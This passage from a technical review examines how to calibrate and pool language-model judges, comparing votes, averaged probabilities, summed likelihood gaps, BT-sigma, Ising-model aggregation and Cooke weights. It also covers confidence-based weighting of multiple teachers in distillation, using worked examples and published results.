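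Even when the pairs match, the target applies only to accepted verdicts as a whole. Suppose a threshold accepts 160 verdicts on coding with 2 errors and 40 on creative writing with 10. The overall error is 6%, so both methods would accept the threshold at a 10% target, but a quarter of the writing verdicts are wrong. An operator who cares about writing needs a separate threshold for it and enough labelled writing pairs to set that threshold.

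As with calibration, the result depends on whose votes serve as labels. Suppose people split 80 to 20 on every pair and the judge always picks the more popular answer. With single votes as labels, no threshold can meet a 10% error target. With majority votes, which Jung and colleagues use where they have several annotators, both methods accept everything and certify a very low error rate, even though a fifth of people reject each verdict. Jung and colleagues report that their cascade tended to abstain on pairs that people found subjective, which helps, but the guarantee doesn't require it to.

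Random mistakes in the labels mostly reduce coverage. When Badshah and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels used to set the threshold, SCOPE's coverage for Llama-3.1-70B on MT-Bench fell from 55% to 15%, and its true error fell to about 5%. The flipped labels looked like extra errors, so the rule became stricter. Mistakes that the annotators share with the judge are more dangerous. If both favor elaborate wrong answers, those errors aren't counted, and the threshold ends up too loose.

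## Combining several judges

A panel of judges can be more accurate than any of its members, but the best way to pool their likelihood gaps depends on how reliable the gaps are. Adding the gaps is the best rule when every judge is calibrated and the judges' errors are independent. Real judges mostly meet neither condition, so a single overconfident judge can outweigh four that are right. Counting votes or averaging probabilities discards some information but limits the harm one judge can do.

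### Votes, averages and sums

Suppose several judges compare answers A and B. A majority vote counts how many judges favour each answer. Averaging takes the mean of their preference probabilities, and summing adds their likelihood gaps, counting a gap in favour of B as negative.

Bayes' rule shows when summing is right. Let $e_k$ stand for judge $k$'s output on the pair. The judges' errors are independent given the correct answer if someone who already knew which answer was better could learn nothing about one judge's mistakes from another's. In that case

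$$\ln\frac{P(\text{A} \mid e_1,\dots,e_n)}{P(\text{B} \mid e_1,\dots,e_n)} = \ln\frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{B})} + \sum_k \ln\frac{P(e_k \mid \text{A})}{P(e_k \mid \text{B})}$$

where "A" and "B" mean that A or B is the better answer. The first term on the right is zero if the two are equally likely to be better, which a random order ensures. Each of the other terms compares how likely a judge's output is when A is better with how likely it is when B is better. For a calibrated judge this is simply the gap. (With one judge the sum has one term, and a calibrated gap is by definition the log-odds that A is better.) So the log-odds for the whole panel are the sum of the gaps.

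If the judges give only verdicts, the same argument leads to a weighted vote. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the best weight for a judge with accuracy $a$ as $\ln[a/(1-a)]$. A judge that is right 73% of the time gets a weight of 1, one that is right 88% gets 2, and one that guesses gets 0.

Now take five judges. One favours the wrong answer by 6 nats, and the other four favour the right answer by 1 nat each.

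| Pooling rule | Support for the wrong answer | Panel picks |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 vote of 5 | Right answer |
| Averaged probabilities | (0.998 + 4 × 0.269) / 5 = 0.41 | Right answer |
| Summed gaps | 6 − 4 = 2 nats, or 0.88 | Wrong answer |
| Summed gaps, first judge's gap divided by 3 | 2 − 4 = −2 nats, or 0.12 | Right answer |

Summing the gaps is reasonable if all five judges are calibrated and independent. A calibrated judge with a gap of 6 nats is wrong about once in 400 verdicts, so four judges that are each wrong more than a quarter of the time shouldn't overrule it. The answer with the larger sum would be right in 88% of such cases, and this case would be one of the other 12%. But few of the judges tested so far come close to being right 399 times in 400 when they are this confident. If the first judge is right 88% of the time at this gap, its gap should be 2 nats, and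 the panel should pick the other answer with a confidence of 0.88. Dividing the first judge's gap by anything more than 1.5 changes the verdict.

Dividing all five gaps by 3 would lower the combined probability of the wrong answer from 0.88 to 0.66, which still leaves it ahead. A temperature shared by the whole panel changes the combined confidence but never which answer comes out ahead, so each judge needs its own correction.

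Averaging the probabilities limits each judge's influence, because no judge in a panel of five can move the average by more than 0.2. When the gaps are very wide, as they are for the many judges whose confidence is nearly always about 0.99, every probability is close to 0 or 1, and the average is practically the share of votes. When the gaps are narrow, each probability is roughly 0.5 plus a quarter of the gap, so the average usually picks the same answer as the sum of the gaps. Dividing all five gaps in the example by 3 raises the average for the wrong answer from 0.41 to 0.51, so averaging then picks the wrong answer, as the sum does.

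Averaging the judges' likelihood gaps is too cautious when the judges have independent evidence. If five such judges are calibrated and each favours A by 1 nat, the gaps should be added, which gives 5 nats, or a probability of 0.993 for A. Averaging them gives 1 nat, or 0.73, which would be right if the judges were five copies of one model.

### What confidence adds to a vote

Tian and colleagues also pooled several judges on their 350 JudgeBench pairs. Majority voting and confidence-weighted voting both got 80.0% right. A version that also gives low-entropy judges more weight got 81.7%, or six more pairs. The best single judge in the same setting got 77.4%.

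These figures are weak evidence about likelihood gaps, because the weights seem to have come from confidence that the judges wrote out, not from their label probabilities. The weights were also probably too similar to overturn a majority often. Accuracy and ECE together set an upper limit on a model's average written confidence, and for 13 of the 14 models in the study that limit is between 0.82 and 0.95. Three judges at 0.82 still outvote two at 0.95. The model with the highest of these averages, Mistral-Nemo, was also the least accurate, at 20.3%. Tian and colleagues don't list which of the models voted.

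Accuracy rose more, to 86.3%, when another model, Qwen3-235B, read the judges' explanations along with their verdicts and made the final decision. It disagreed with the majority verdict on 46 pairs and was right on 34 of them. But GPT-4o in the same role disagreed with the majority on 118 pairs and was right on 6, which lowered accuracy to 49.7%. Seven of the twelve models tried in this role did worse than a plain majority vote.

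Weighting votes by written confidence helped in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), which combined 16 samples from a single model, GPT-4.1 nano, on eight classification tasks. One likely reason is that all 16 confidence scores were on the same scale, so weighting required only that more confident answers be right more often. The researchers don't treat the result as evidence of calibration. The comparison is also imperfect because the prompt for the unweighted vote didn't ask for confidence.

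The strongest evidence for keeping probabilities comes from *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, which pooled nine small models of up to 3 billion parameters on 1,560 questions, mostly multiple-choice. Each model answered every question eight times. The table's columns show how much of this data the pooling rule could use, and its rows how the rule weighted the models.

| Weights | One answer per model | Most common of eight answers | Shares of all eight answers |
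|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 63.0% | 63.1% | 71.4% |
| From accuracy on labelled questions | 73.0% | 73.4% | 76.2% |
| Estimated without labels | 72.3% | 74.7% | 76.9% |

The middle column shows that the 8.4-point gain with equal weights came from keeping the shares, not from the extra sampling. When the models were weighted, though, keeping the shares added only 2 or 3 points over using the most common answer. This suggests that part of the original gain came from what was in effect hidden weighting, since a weak model that spreads its answers over several options has less influence than one that keeps giving the same answer. Judges that put 0.99 on nearly every verdict would provide much less of this information.

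The weights in the last row come only from agreement among the models. The method starts with a guess at each model's reliability and uses it to estimate how probable each answer is. It then re-estimates each model's reliability from how often it chose the probable answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. This method worked about as well as using labels. But the whole panel beat its best single member by only about 2 points (76.9% against 75.0%), and the plain majority vote was 12 points worse than that member.

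The panel's combined confidence was almost useless as an estimate of accuracy, averaging 0.991 when accuracy was 76.9% (ECE 0.223). Part of the excess probably arose because the calculation counts a model's eight samples as eight separate pieces of evidence. The models also gave the same wrong answers more often than they would have if their errors were independent. A pooling rule can therefore choose answers well and still assign them far too much confidence. The test used questions with known answers, not preferences between two replies.

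### Learning each judge's scale without labels

The worked case needs a separate correction for each judge, which normally requires labelled pairs. *Who can we trust?* proposes BT-sigma, a method that is meant to estimate the corrections from the judges' comparisons alone.

It builds on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every answer a score $s$ and takes the probability that answer $i$ beats answer $j$ to be $\sigma(s_i - s_j)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. BT-sigma adds a scale $d_k$ for each judge, so that judge $k$ should prefer $i$ with probability $\sigma((s_i - s_j)/d_k)$. It then looks for the scores and scales that best fit the probabilities $p_{ij}^{(k)}$ that the judges actually gave, by maximising

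$$\sum_k \sum_{(i,j)} \left[ p_{ij}^{(k)} \ln \sigma\!\left(\frac{s_i - s_j}{d_k}\right) + \left(1 - p_{ij}^{(k)}\right) \ln\!\left(1 - \sigma\!\left(\frac{s_i - s_j}{d_k}\right)\right) \right]$$

Only the relative sizes of the scales matter, since doubling every score and every scale changes nothing.

Suppose a judge compares three answers and prefers A to B by 2 nats, B to C by 2 nats, and A to C by 4 nats. Scores spaced 2 apart fit these gaps exactly. Another judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by 2 nats. No set of scores fits this cycle. If the rest of the panel ranks the answers A, B, C at equal distances, the best fit gives this judge an infinite scale, which removes its influence on the ranking. With only two answers per prompt, a judge's preferences can't form a cycle, so the method suits tasks where judges compare many answers to the same prompt.

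The researchers tested it with eight open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters as judges. For each of 100 news articles (SummEval), the judges compared every pair of 16 summaries, and for each of 60 dialogues (Topical-Chat), they compared every pair of six replies. The table shows the average rank correlation with human scores, where 1 means identical rankings.

| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
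|---|---|---|
| Averaged probabilities | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| Bradley–Terry on verdicts only | 0.473 | 0.573 |
| Bradley–Terry on probabilities | 0.494 | 0.585 |
| The same, after temperature scaling each judge | 0.502 | 0.584 |
| BT-sigma | 0.505 | 0.599 |
| Gemma-2-9B alone, Bradley–Terry on probabilities | 0.504 | 0.594 |
| Gemma-2-9B alone, Bradley–Terry on verdicts only | 0.500 | 0.637 |

BT-sigma did slightly better than temperature scaling, even though the temperatures came from human labels on the test data. But most of the improvement over averaging came from fitting one ranking to all the comparisons, and the learned scales added only about 0.01. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel on SummEval and clearly better on Topical-Chat, but an operator without labels wouldn't know which judge was best.

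The size of a single judge's gap can be misleading. On each dataset, six of the eight judges produced a better ranking when the researchers used only the verdicts and discarded the probabilities. When the researchers pooled the judges, keeping the probabilities produced the better ranking, probably because the noise in different judges' gaps partly cancels out.

### Consistency is not correctness

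BT-sigma's scales closely track each judge's consistency. Across the eight judges, the correlation between the inverse of the scale and the share of triples without cycles was 0.90 on SummEval and 0.93 on Topical-Chat. The inverse scale's correlation with the judge's agreement with people was weaker, at 0.72 and 0.67. With only eight judges, the 95% interval for the 0.72 runs from about 0.04 to 0.95.

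In these tests, consistent judges also tended to be better ones, which is unsurprising because the inconsistent judges were small models that sometimes answered almost at random. This might not hold among stronger judges. A judge that always prefers the longer answer would look perfectly reliable, because answers can always be ranked by length and its preferences would never form a cycle. If most of the panel shares that bias, the final ranking will have it too, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can tell a consistent, biased majority from a correct minority without labels.

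BT-sigma also has a problem with judges that are consistent and overconfident. If one judge's gaps are always three times as wide as everyone else's, BT-sigma gives it a third of their scale. This converts its gaps to the common scale, as the worked case needs, but a smaller scale in the model also means a sharper judge, so the fit gives its probabilities three times the weight. If we fit the worked case's pair by itself, with a scale of 1/3 for the first of the five judges and 1 for the others, the wrong answer comes out slightly ahead, whereas the plain average favoured the right one. BT-sigma therefore protects a panel against erratic judges much better than against confidently mistaken ones.

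Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) developed nearly the same model for plain verdicts in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*. They warn that the number learned for each judge measures how sharply the judge separates the answers in the panel's own ranking, not whether the judge is objectively correct. They used the model to rank chatbots with ten judges on conversations from Chatbot Arena. The weighted ranking had a correlation of 0.996 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.970 when all judges counted equally. Weighting also moved GPT-4 from third place to first.

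Their simulations also show why more data makes it worse to treat unequal judges as equal. The estimated scores stay biased while the confidence intervals around them shrink, so the intervals contain the true scores less and less often. Both their model and BT-sigma assume that the judges' errors are independent.

### Judges that share errors

In the worked case, dividing the first judge's gap by 3 made the sum favour the right answer by 2 nats. But if the other four judges are copies of one model, together they provide only one judge's evidence, worth 1 nat, and the 4 to 1 vote is really 1 to 1. The correct total is then 2 − 1 = 1 nat for the wrong answer, so the panel should pick that answer with a confidence of 0.73. It errs here because the evidence is misleading, not because of how the gaps were pooled. Calibrating each judge separately does not stop the copies' shared evidence from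 being counted more than once.

Real judges lie somewhere between copies and strangers. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, since with that correlation the formula can never exceed 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6.

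Estimates from other panels are similarly low.

| Study | Task | Judges | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | Language inference | 9 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Preference pairs | 10 | 3.5 |
| *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* | Three language-inference tasks | 32 | 2.0–2.2 |
| *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* | Toxic comments | 32 | 1.7 |

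*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) is the most relevant study here because its judges compared pairs of answers. It points out that the discount applies even when all ten judges agree. If each is right 75% of the time, ten independent judges in agreement would give 11 nats, or a confidence of 0.99998. Scaling this down to 3.5 judges gives about 3.9 nats, or 0.98. This conversion is rough, but it shows how much unanimity can exaggerate the evidence. In panels of 100 pairs, a statistical test found a significant result 79% of the time when it treated all 1,000 votes as independent, compared with 52% when it counted each pair once.

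Choosing judges from different companies helps only somewhat, because changing the model family, the prompt or the random training seed didn't remove the shared errors. Two Qwen judges that differed only in their training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

Judges' errors can be correlated just because some pairs are harder than others, even if the judges share no blind spot. Suppose every judge is right on 95% of easy pairs and 55% of hard ones, the two kinds are equally common, and the judges are otherwise independent. Their errors have a correlation of 0.21, so by the formula ten judges count as 3.4 independent ones. Likelihood gaps could do better than votes here. If each judge is calibrated on both kinds of pair, its gap is 2.9 nats on easy pairs and 0.2 on hard ones, and adding the judges' gaps gives the right combined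 confidence for each kind. The discount is needed only for shared errors that the gaps don't reflect.

There is also evidence of those errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. Difficulty alone can't easily explain this, because the task normally has three possible labels, and nine judges guessing at random would all be wrong on only about 26 items. About half of the unanimous errors came from the judges predicting "contradiction" too often, which looks like a shared bias. Some of the others may be items where people disagree and the official label is doubtful.

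Li, Yu and Li (2026) address that possibility in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* by comparing the panel with the votes of 100 people on each item instead of a single label. The votes of 32 judges matched the human vote shares as closely as those of 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar judges raised that range only to 2.4 to 4.0. A panel's worth therefore depends on what it is supposed to estimate, but on disputed items even a very large panel is a poor substitute for asking ten people.

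In the same study, taking the most accurate models was never the best choice for panels of five or seven judges, because the top models tend to make the same mistakes. Replacing one or two of them with models ranked 15th or lower raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and made the panel's errors clearly more varied. The search for the best panel and the scoring used the same items, so the gain in accuracy would probably be smaller on new ones.

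Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, build the dependence into the pooling rule. An Ising model, which comes from physics, gives each pair of judges a number for how strongly they tend to vote together. The log-odds that the label is 1 then take the form

$$b_0 + \sum_j a_j J_j + \sum_{j<k} b_{jk} J_j J_k$$

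where $J_j$ is 1 if judge $j$ votes for label 1 and 0 otherwise. The last sum lets the rule treat a joint vote by two judges as worth more or less than their separate votes. Weighted voting leaves it out, which is optimal if the judges are independent given the label.

The paper proves that the loss from wrongly assuming independence can persist however many judges there are. In its example, every judge is better than chance. When the true label is 1, the judges nearly all vote together, usually for 1 but sometimes for 0. When the true label is 0, they lean towards 0 without nearly all voting together. A near-unanimous vote for 0 is therefore evidence that the label is 1, but a rule that assumes independence counts it as overwhelming evidence for 0. As the number of judges grows, this rule's error rate stays the same, while the best rule's error rate falls to zero.

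Six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, then labelled real items. The table shows accuracy. No method used labelled examples for fitting.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Ising, same links for both labels | Ising, separate links for each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Is a comment toxic? | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
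| Is a summary correct? | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

These were yes-or-no questions about single items, and comparing two answers is simpler. If the answers appear in random order, "A is better" and "B is better" differ only in name, so the dependence between judges should be the same whichever answer is better. The products of votes then cancel out of the formula, and the best rule is a weighted vote. The weights still have to account for the overlap between judges. Balasubramanian and colleagues stress that agreement due to a shared failure should be discounted instead of counted several times.

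### Weights earned on test questions

With some labelled questions, an operator can make judges earn their influence. Roger Cooke developed a method of this kind for human experts, who first answer "seed" questions with known answers and then count for more or less depending on how good their probabilities were. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, apply a version of it to language models. Model $i$ gets a score $S_i$, the average log-probability it gave to the correct answers of $N$ seed questions, and a weight $w_i$ based on that score:

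$$S_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ln p_i(\text{correct answer}_j), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_m e^{S_m}}$$

The panel's answer is the weighted average of the models' probabilities. They calculate a separate set of weights for each subject.

Suppose the first judge in the worked case always has a gap of 6 nats and is right on 80% of the seed questions, while the other four always have a gap of 1 nat and are right on 73%. The first judge scores −1.20, because it is penalized 6 nats for each wrong answer, and the others score −0.58. Although the first judge is the most accurate on the panel, it gets a weight of 0.12, while each of the others gets 0.22. Replacing equal weights with these lowers the averaged probability of the wrong answer from 0.41 to 0.36.

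Penalizing overconfidence this way is safe but wastes some information. The same seed questions can be used to correct the first judge's gap from 6 nats to 1.4, which would give it a score of −0.50 and the largest weight. It therefore makes sense to correct each judge's gaps before setting its weight.

Zheng and Zhang tested two panels on the exam MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro. One panel had three strong models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4), and the other had the same three plus four mostly weaker ones. The models wrote out their probabilities, so this study doesn't test token probabilities either. The table shows accuracy in percent.

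| Panel and exam | Best single model | Majority vote | Equal average | Cooke weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, MMLU | 93.8 | 94.2 | 93.9 | 94.0 |
| Three models, MMLU-Pro | 87.8 | 87.0 | 86.0 | 88.0 |
| Seven models, MMLU | 93.5 | 92.3 | 92.1 | 94.3 |
| Seven models, MMLU-Pro | 88.0 | 84.2 | 83.8 | 87.8 |

Among similar, strong models the weights made little difference. They mattered more in the mixed panel, where the weaker models made the vote and the equal average worse. Still, seven weighted models did no better on MMLU-Pro than the best one alone. The weighted panel's main advantage there was making fewer confident mistakes. It was wrong with a confidence above 0.7 on 1.8% of questions, compared with 3.3% for the best single model and 5.0% for the majority vote.

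Weights help most when some judges are unreliable in particular areas. In one test, the researchers added five artificial experts, some of them confidently wrong about economics, to three real models. On economics questions, the majority vote got 71.6% right and the equally weighted average got 67.4%. Cooke weights set separately for each subject got 88.9%, compared with 84.7% when each model kept one weight across all subjects.

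Separate weights need more seed questions, however. With five per subject in the mixed panel, they scored 85.9% on MMLU-Pro, slightly below the 86.5% from one overall weight per model. With fifty per subject, they scored 87.4%, and the overall weights scored 86.8%. For a panel of judges, the seed questions would be labelled pairs of answers and would have to resemble the pairs the panel will judge later.

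Cooke's method scores each judge separately, so two copies of a good judge get twice the influence of one. An operator with several hundred labelled pairs could instead fit multipliers for all the judges' gaps together, which extends Platt scaling from one judge to several. The fit shrinks an overconfident judge's gaps and gives two near-copies a combined weight roughly equal to that of one judge. The total is still a sum of gaps, but its scale now depends on how often the panel was right. With many similar judges and few labels, the individual multipliers become unstable, so a small panel of judges with different weaknesses is easier to fit. The operator should still check on fresh pairs that the panel beats its best single member, since several of the panels described here barely did.

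## Weighting several teachers in training

A mistake by a panel of judges on one pair affects only that pair, but when the same models act as teachers, the student learns the mistake and repeats it on similar pairs long after training. Many published methods give more weight to the more confident teacher. In tests so far, this has usually done slightly better than equal weights and sometimes clearly worse. Those tests cover images, summaries, mathematics, code and similar tasks, and there seems to be no direct test on disputed preferences or values.

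### From a teacher's probability to a student's gap

A soft label is a training target that keeps the teacher's probability, whereas a hard label keeps only its choice. Suppose a teacher gives answer A a preference probability of $p$, and the student's gap in favour of A is $g$. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$L(g) = -p\ln\sigma(g) - (1-p)\ln\bigl(1-\sigma(g)\bigr), \qquad \frac{dL}{dg} = \sigma(g) - p$$

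where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Training pulls the student's own preference probability towards $p$, and the pull grows with the distance between the two. For a student at 0.5, a target of 0.95 pulls 4.5 times as hard as a target of 0.60. A teacher's confidence therefore works as a weight even when there is only one teacher.

Random mistakes in a teacher's labels mostly cancel out. Suppose a teacher always assigns probability 0.95 to the answer it picks, and picks the worse answer in a random tenth of a group of similar pairs. The average target for the better answer is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, so the student learns the right preference for the whole group. Mistakes don't cancel when they follow a pattern. If the teacher picks the worse answer whenever it is more elaborate, every such pair trains the student toward the same mistake, and more labels from that teacher only make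 the student copy it more exactly.

If the student is a reward model, reinforcement learning can later enlarge the error. With a penalty of 0.1, a 0.4-nat error in the reward model can become a 4-nat error in the final model.

### Clamped labels in Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues faced this problem in 2022 with a single teacher. They trained a reward model on 135,296 helpfulness comparisons labelled by humans and 182,831 harmlessness comparisons labelled by a language model. Drawing one of 16 principles at random for each harmlessness label made the reward model more robust than using the same principle throughout, presumably because the quirks of individual wordings partly cancelled out.

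They clamped only the probabilities that followed written reasoning. Clamping them to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and clamping them to between 40% and 60%, the range they kept, helped more.

Clamping replaces any probability above 0.6 with 0.6 and any below 0.4 with 0.4. Because nearly all of these probabilities were extreme, nearly all the targets became 0.4 or 0.6, which keeps the teacher's choice but discards its confidence. Wrong labels then do much less damage, because a target of 0.99 corresponds to a gap of 4.6 nats and a target of 0.6 to a gap of 0.41. With a penalty of 0.1, fully trained models would turn those into gaps of 46 and 4 nats. Consistent with this, Bai and colleagues report that models trained without the clamp learned to give more extreme responses. The clamp probably also stopped the harmlessness labels from overwhelming the human labels for helpfulness in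 the same reward model.

The 60% limit wasn't an estimate of the teacher's accuracy. If a teacher is correct on 90% of pairs, the target should be 0.9, a gap of 2.2 nats, and a clamp at 0.6 makes the student far too unsure. The evidence for the clamp is also only qualitative. Fitting a temperature, or averaging over several explanations of each pair, would keep more of the teacher's information.

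### One confident teacher against two

Suppose three teachers give the wrong answer probabilities of 0.95, 0.20 and 0.20. With equal weights, the student's target probability for the wrong answer is (0.95 + 0.20 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.45, so the student learns a slight preference for the right answer.

A common alternative is to weight each teacher by the inverse of its entropy $H_k$:

$$w_k = \frac{1/H_k}{\sum_j 1/H_j}$$

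The entropy is 0.199 nats for the teacher at 0.95 and 0.500 for each of the others, so the weights are 0.56, 0.22 and 0.22. The target becomes 0.56 × 0.95 + 0.44 × 0.20 = 0.62, and the student learns to prefer the wrong answer by about half a nat. The student will learn to prefer the wrong answer under any rule that gives the confident teacher more than 40% of the weight in this average.

*Adaptive Weighting in Knowledge Distillation* (Flouro and Chadwick, 2026) illustrates the same rule with an example in which the confident teacher is right. That teacher gives the correct token a probability of 0.8, and a less certain teacher gives it 0.4. Equal weights set the target at 0.60, and inverse-entropy weights raise it to 0.66. (The paper reports 0.68, but its entropies don't match its probabilities.) Both teachers already ranked the correct token first, so the weights could only strengthen a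 correct choice. The calculation doesn't depend on which token is correct. If the correct token had been the one to which the confident teacher gave 0.15 and the other teacher gave 0.35, the same weights would have lowered its target from 0.25 to 0.22.

The paper also considers a teacher that puts 0.95 on a wrong label, and suggests a minimum weight for every teacher, such as 0.2. This keeps one teacher from getting nearly all the weight, but it wouldn't change the three-teacher case, where the less confident teachers already have 0.22 each. The paper's convergence theorem doesn't help either, because under its assumptions the student ends up matching the weighted target even if that target is wrong.

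### Entropy, true labels and agreement

Yin, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *H-OPD*, use entropy weights in on-policy distillation. In this kind of training the student writes its own response, and the teachers supply next-token probabilities at each step for it to match. One teacher sees an image and the other reads a description of it. At each token, the weight of the teacher that sees the image is

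$$\lambda = \frac{e^{-H_V/\tau}}{e^{-H_V/\tau} + e^{-H_T/\tau}}$$

where $H_V$ is its entropy and $H_T$ is the text teacher's. A large $\tau$ makes the weights nearly equal, and a small one gives nearly all the weight to the more confident teacher.

A student with 2 billion parameters averaged 48.1 on 11 benchmarks before training, 51.1 after training with only the image teacher, and 53.5 after training with both teachers. Because the entropy weights were added along with the second teacher, these scores don't show how much the weights contributed. The results for different values of $\tau$ are more informative. On MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, the student scored 33.5 at $\tau = 0.5$, 32.3 at 1.5, and 31.0 at 0.1, compared with 30.9 for the image teacher alone. At 0.1, the student followed the more confident teacher almost exclusively, which removed most of the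 benefit of having two. On MathVista, a similar benchmark, changing $\tau$ made less than a point of difference. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that low entropy doesn't always mean that a token is correct.

Some teachers also have lower entropy than others almost everywhere. In *MOPD-Router* (2026), a mathematics teacher was the most confident of three at about 70% of token positions and a code teacher at about 9%, and this pattern held throughout training. Putting the teachers' entropies on a common scale helped only marginally. The paper notes that a teacher with high entropy can still give useful guidance, for example where several next words are equally good.

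True labels offer better protection. Zhang, Chen and Wang (2022), in *Confidence-Aware Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation*, warned that entropy weights favour a sharp prediction whether or not it is correct. They base each teacher's weight on its loss for the true label instead. If $K$ teachers give the correct answer probabilities $c_1$ to $c_K$, their rule is equivalent to

$$w_k = \frac{1}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{1/c_k}{\sum_j 1/c_j}\right)$$

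In the three-teacher case, the correct answer has probabilities of 0.05, 0.80 and 0.80. The confident teacher's weight falls to 0.06, and the target for the wrong answer falls to 0.24.

The table applies several rules to the same case. The written-confidence rule is from *MAD-OPD* (2026), where teachers debate and then report their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. The rows with $\tau$ extend Yin and colleagues' formula to three teachers.

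| Weighting rule | Confident teacher's weight | Target for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| True label | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Equal weights | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Written confidence of 95, 80 and 80 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Entropy, τ = 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Inverse entropy | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Entropy, τ = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, with eight combinations of teachers and student. In all eight, their students were 0.2 to 1.9 points more accurate than students trained with entropy weights. Entropy weights beat plain averaging in six. But Zhang and colleagues' method also trains the student to copy the teachers' internal features, which explains part of the gain. When they removed that step in one combination, accuracy was 68.1%, below the 68.9% from plain averaging. With the step in place, replacing their weights with equal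 ones lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. The weights therefore seem to help, but perhaps only when the student also copies the teachers' features.

Sumit, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low-Resource Abstractive Summarization*, combine confidence weights with an agreement gate. The more confident of two teachers gets more weight, and the gate sets how much the student learns from the teachers and how much from a human-written summary. Agreement $A$ is 1 if the teachers' distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap at all. The teachers' share is

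$$\lambda = \sigma\bigl(5(A - 0.5)\bigr)$$

which ranges from 0.08 to 0.92. If one teacher gives the wrong answer 0.95 and the other gives it 0.20, agreement is 0.52 and the teachers keep 53% of the influence, even though they favour opposite answers. Their confidence-weighted target for the wrong answer is 0.66, and mixing in the correct label lowers it to 0.34. The gate can't help when both teachers are confidently wrong in the same way, because it then relies on them almost entirely. Shared errors of this kind are common among judges.

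The researchers used teachers with 32 billion and 14 billion parameters to train a 3-billion-parameter student to summarise Bangla texts. ROUGE-L measures how closely the student's summaries match the wording of human-written ones.

| Training method | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Human-written summaries, no teachers | 0.216 |
| Two teachers with fixed weights | 0.210 |
| Confidence weights and agreement gate | 0.177 |
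| Agreement gate only | 0.176 |
| Confidence weights only | 0.117 |

Confidence weights did worst, but the weights may not be the cause. The formula never gives either teacher more than 73% of the weight, and each teacher did well when used alone, so a different mix of the two is unlikely to explain such a large drop. The confidence-only version may also have trained without the human-written summaries. The results are clearer evidence that the student didn't need either teacher for this task.

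### TrustMOPD and change from a shared reference

In *Distill What You Trust*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) present TrustMOPD, a method that replaces confidence with a measure of how much specialist training changed each teacher. The three teachers are copies of one 3-billion-parameter model, each further trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code or following instructions. The original model is the reference, and another copy of it is the student.

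At each token of the student's response, the method takes the student's 128 most likely next tokens. For each token $v$, it compares the probability from teacher $k$ with the probability from the reference, subtracts the average over the 128 tokens, and combines the results into one number, the displacement $\rho_k$:

$$d_k(v) = \ln\frac{q_k(v)}{q_{\text{ref}}(v)} - \frac{1}{128}\sum_{u}\ln\frac{q_k(u)}{q_{\text{ref}}(u)}, \qquad \rho_k = \sqrt{\sum_v d_k(v)^2}$$

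The difference between two tokens' values of $d_k$ is the change in the likelihood gap between them, and the DPO margin is $\beta$ times this change. With only two candidate answers, the displacement would be the absolute change in the gap divided by $\sqrt{2}$. A teacher therefore scores highly where training changed its preferences a lot, regardless of how confident it is now.

The raw size of the displacement is misleading. On mathematics prompts, it averaged 6.33 for the code teacher and 4.08 for the mathematics teacher, so raw scores would favour the wrong specialist. The code teacher had moved further from the reference in general. Training runs differ in length, reward scale and penalty strength, and in the ideal case halving the penalty doubles every change in the gap.

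Sun and colleagues correct for this by dividing each teacher's displacement by its average $\mu_k$ over responses that the untrained student wrote to a sample of prompts. This requires no labels. For prompts that each test one skill, the average was 7.482 for the code teacher, 3.640 for the mathematics teacher and 1.722 for the instruction teacher. On mathematics prompts, the corrected scores are 0.85 for the code teacher and 1.12 for the mathematics teacher, which puts them in the right order. The weights are

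$$w_k = \frac{(\rho_k/\mu_k)^7}{\sum_j(\rho_j/\mu_j)^7}$$

The seventh power turns small differences in score into large differences in weight. It gives the mathematics teacher about 84% of the weight when applied to the average scores on mathematics prompts. With the raw displacements, the code teacher would get about 96%. The actual weights vary from token to token, and the mathematics teacher received an average of 69% on these prompts.

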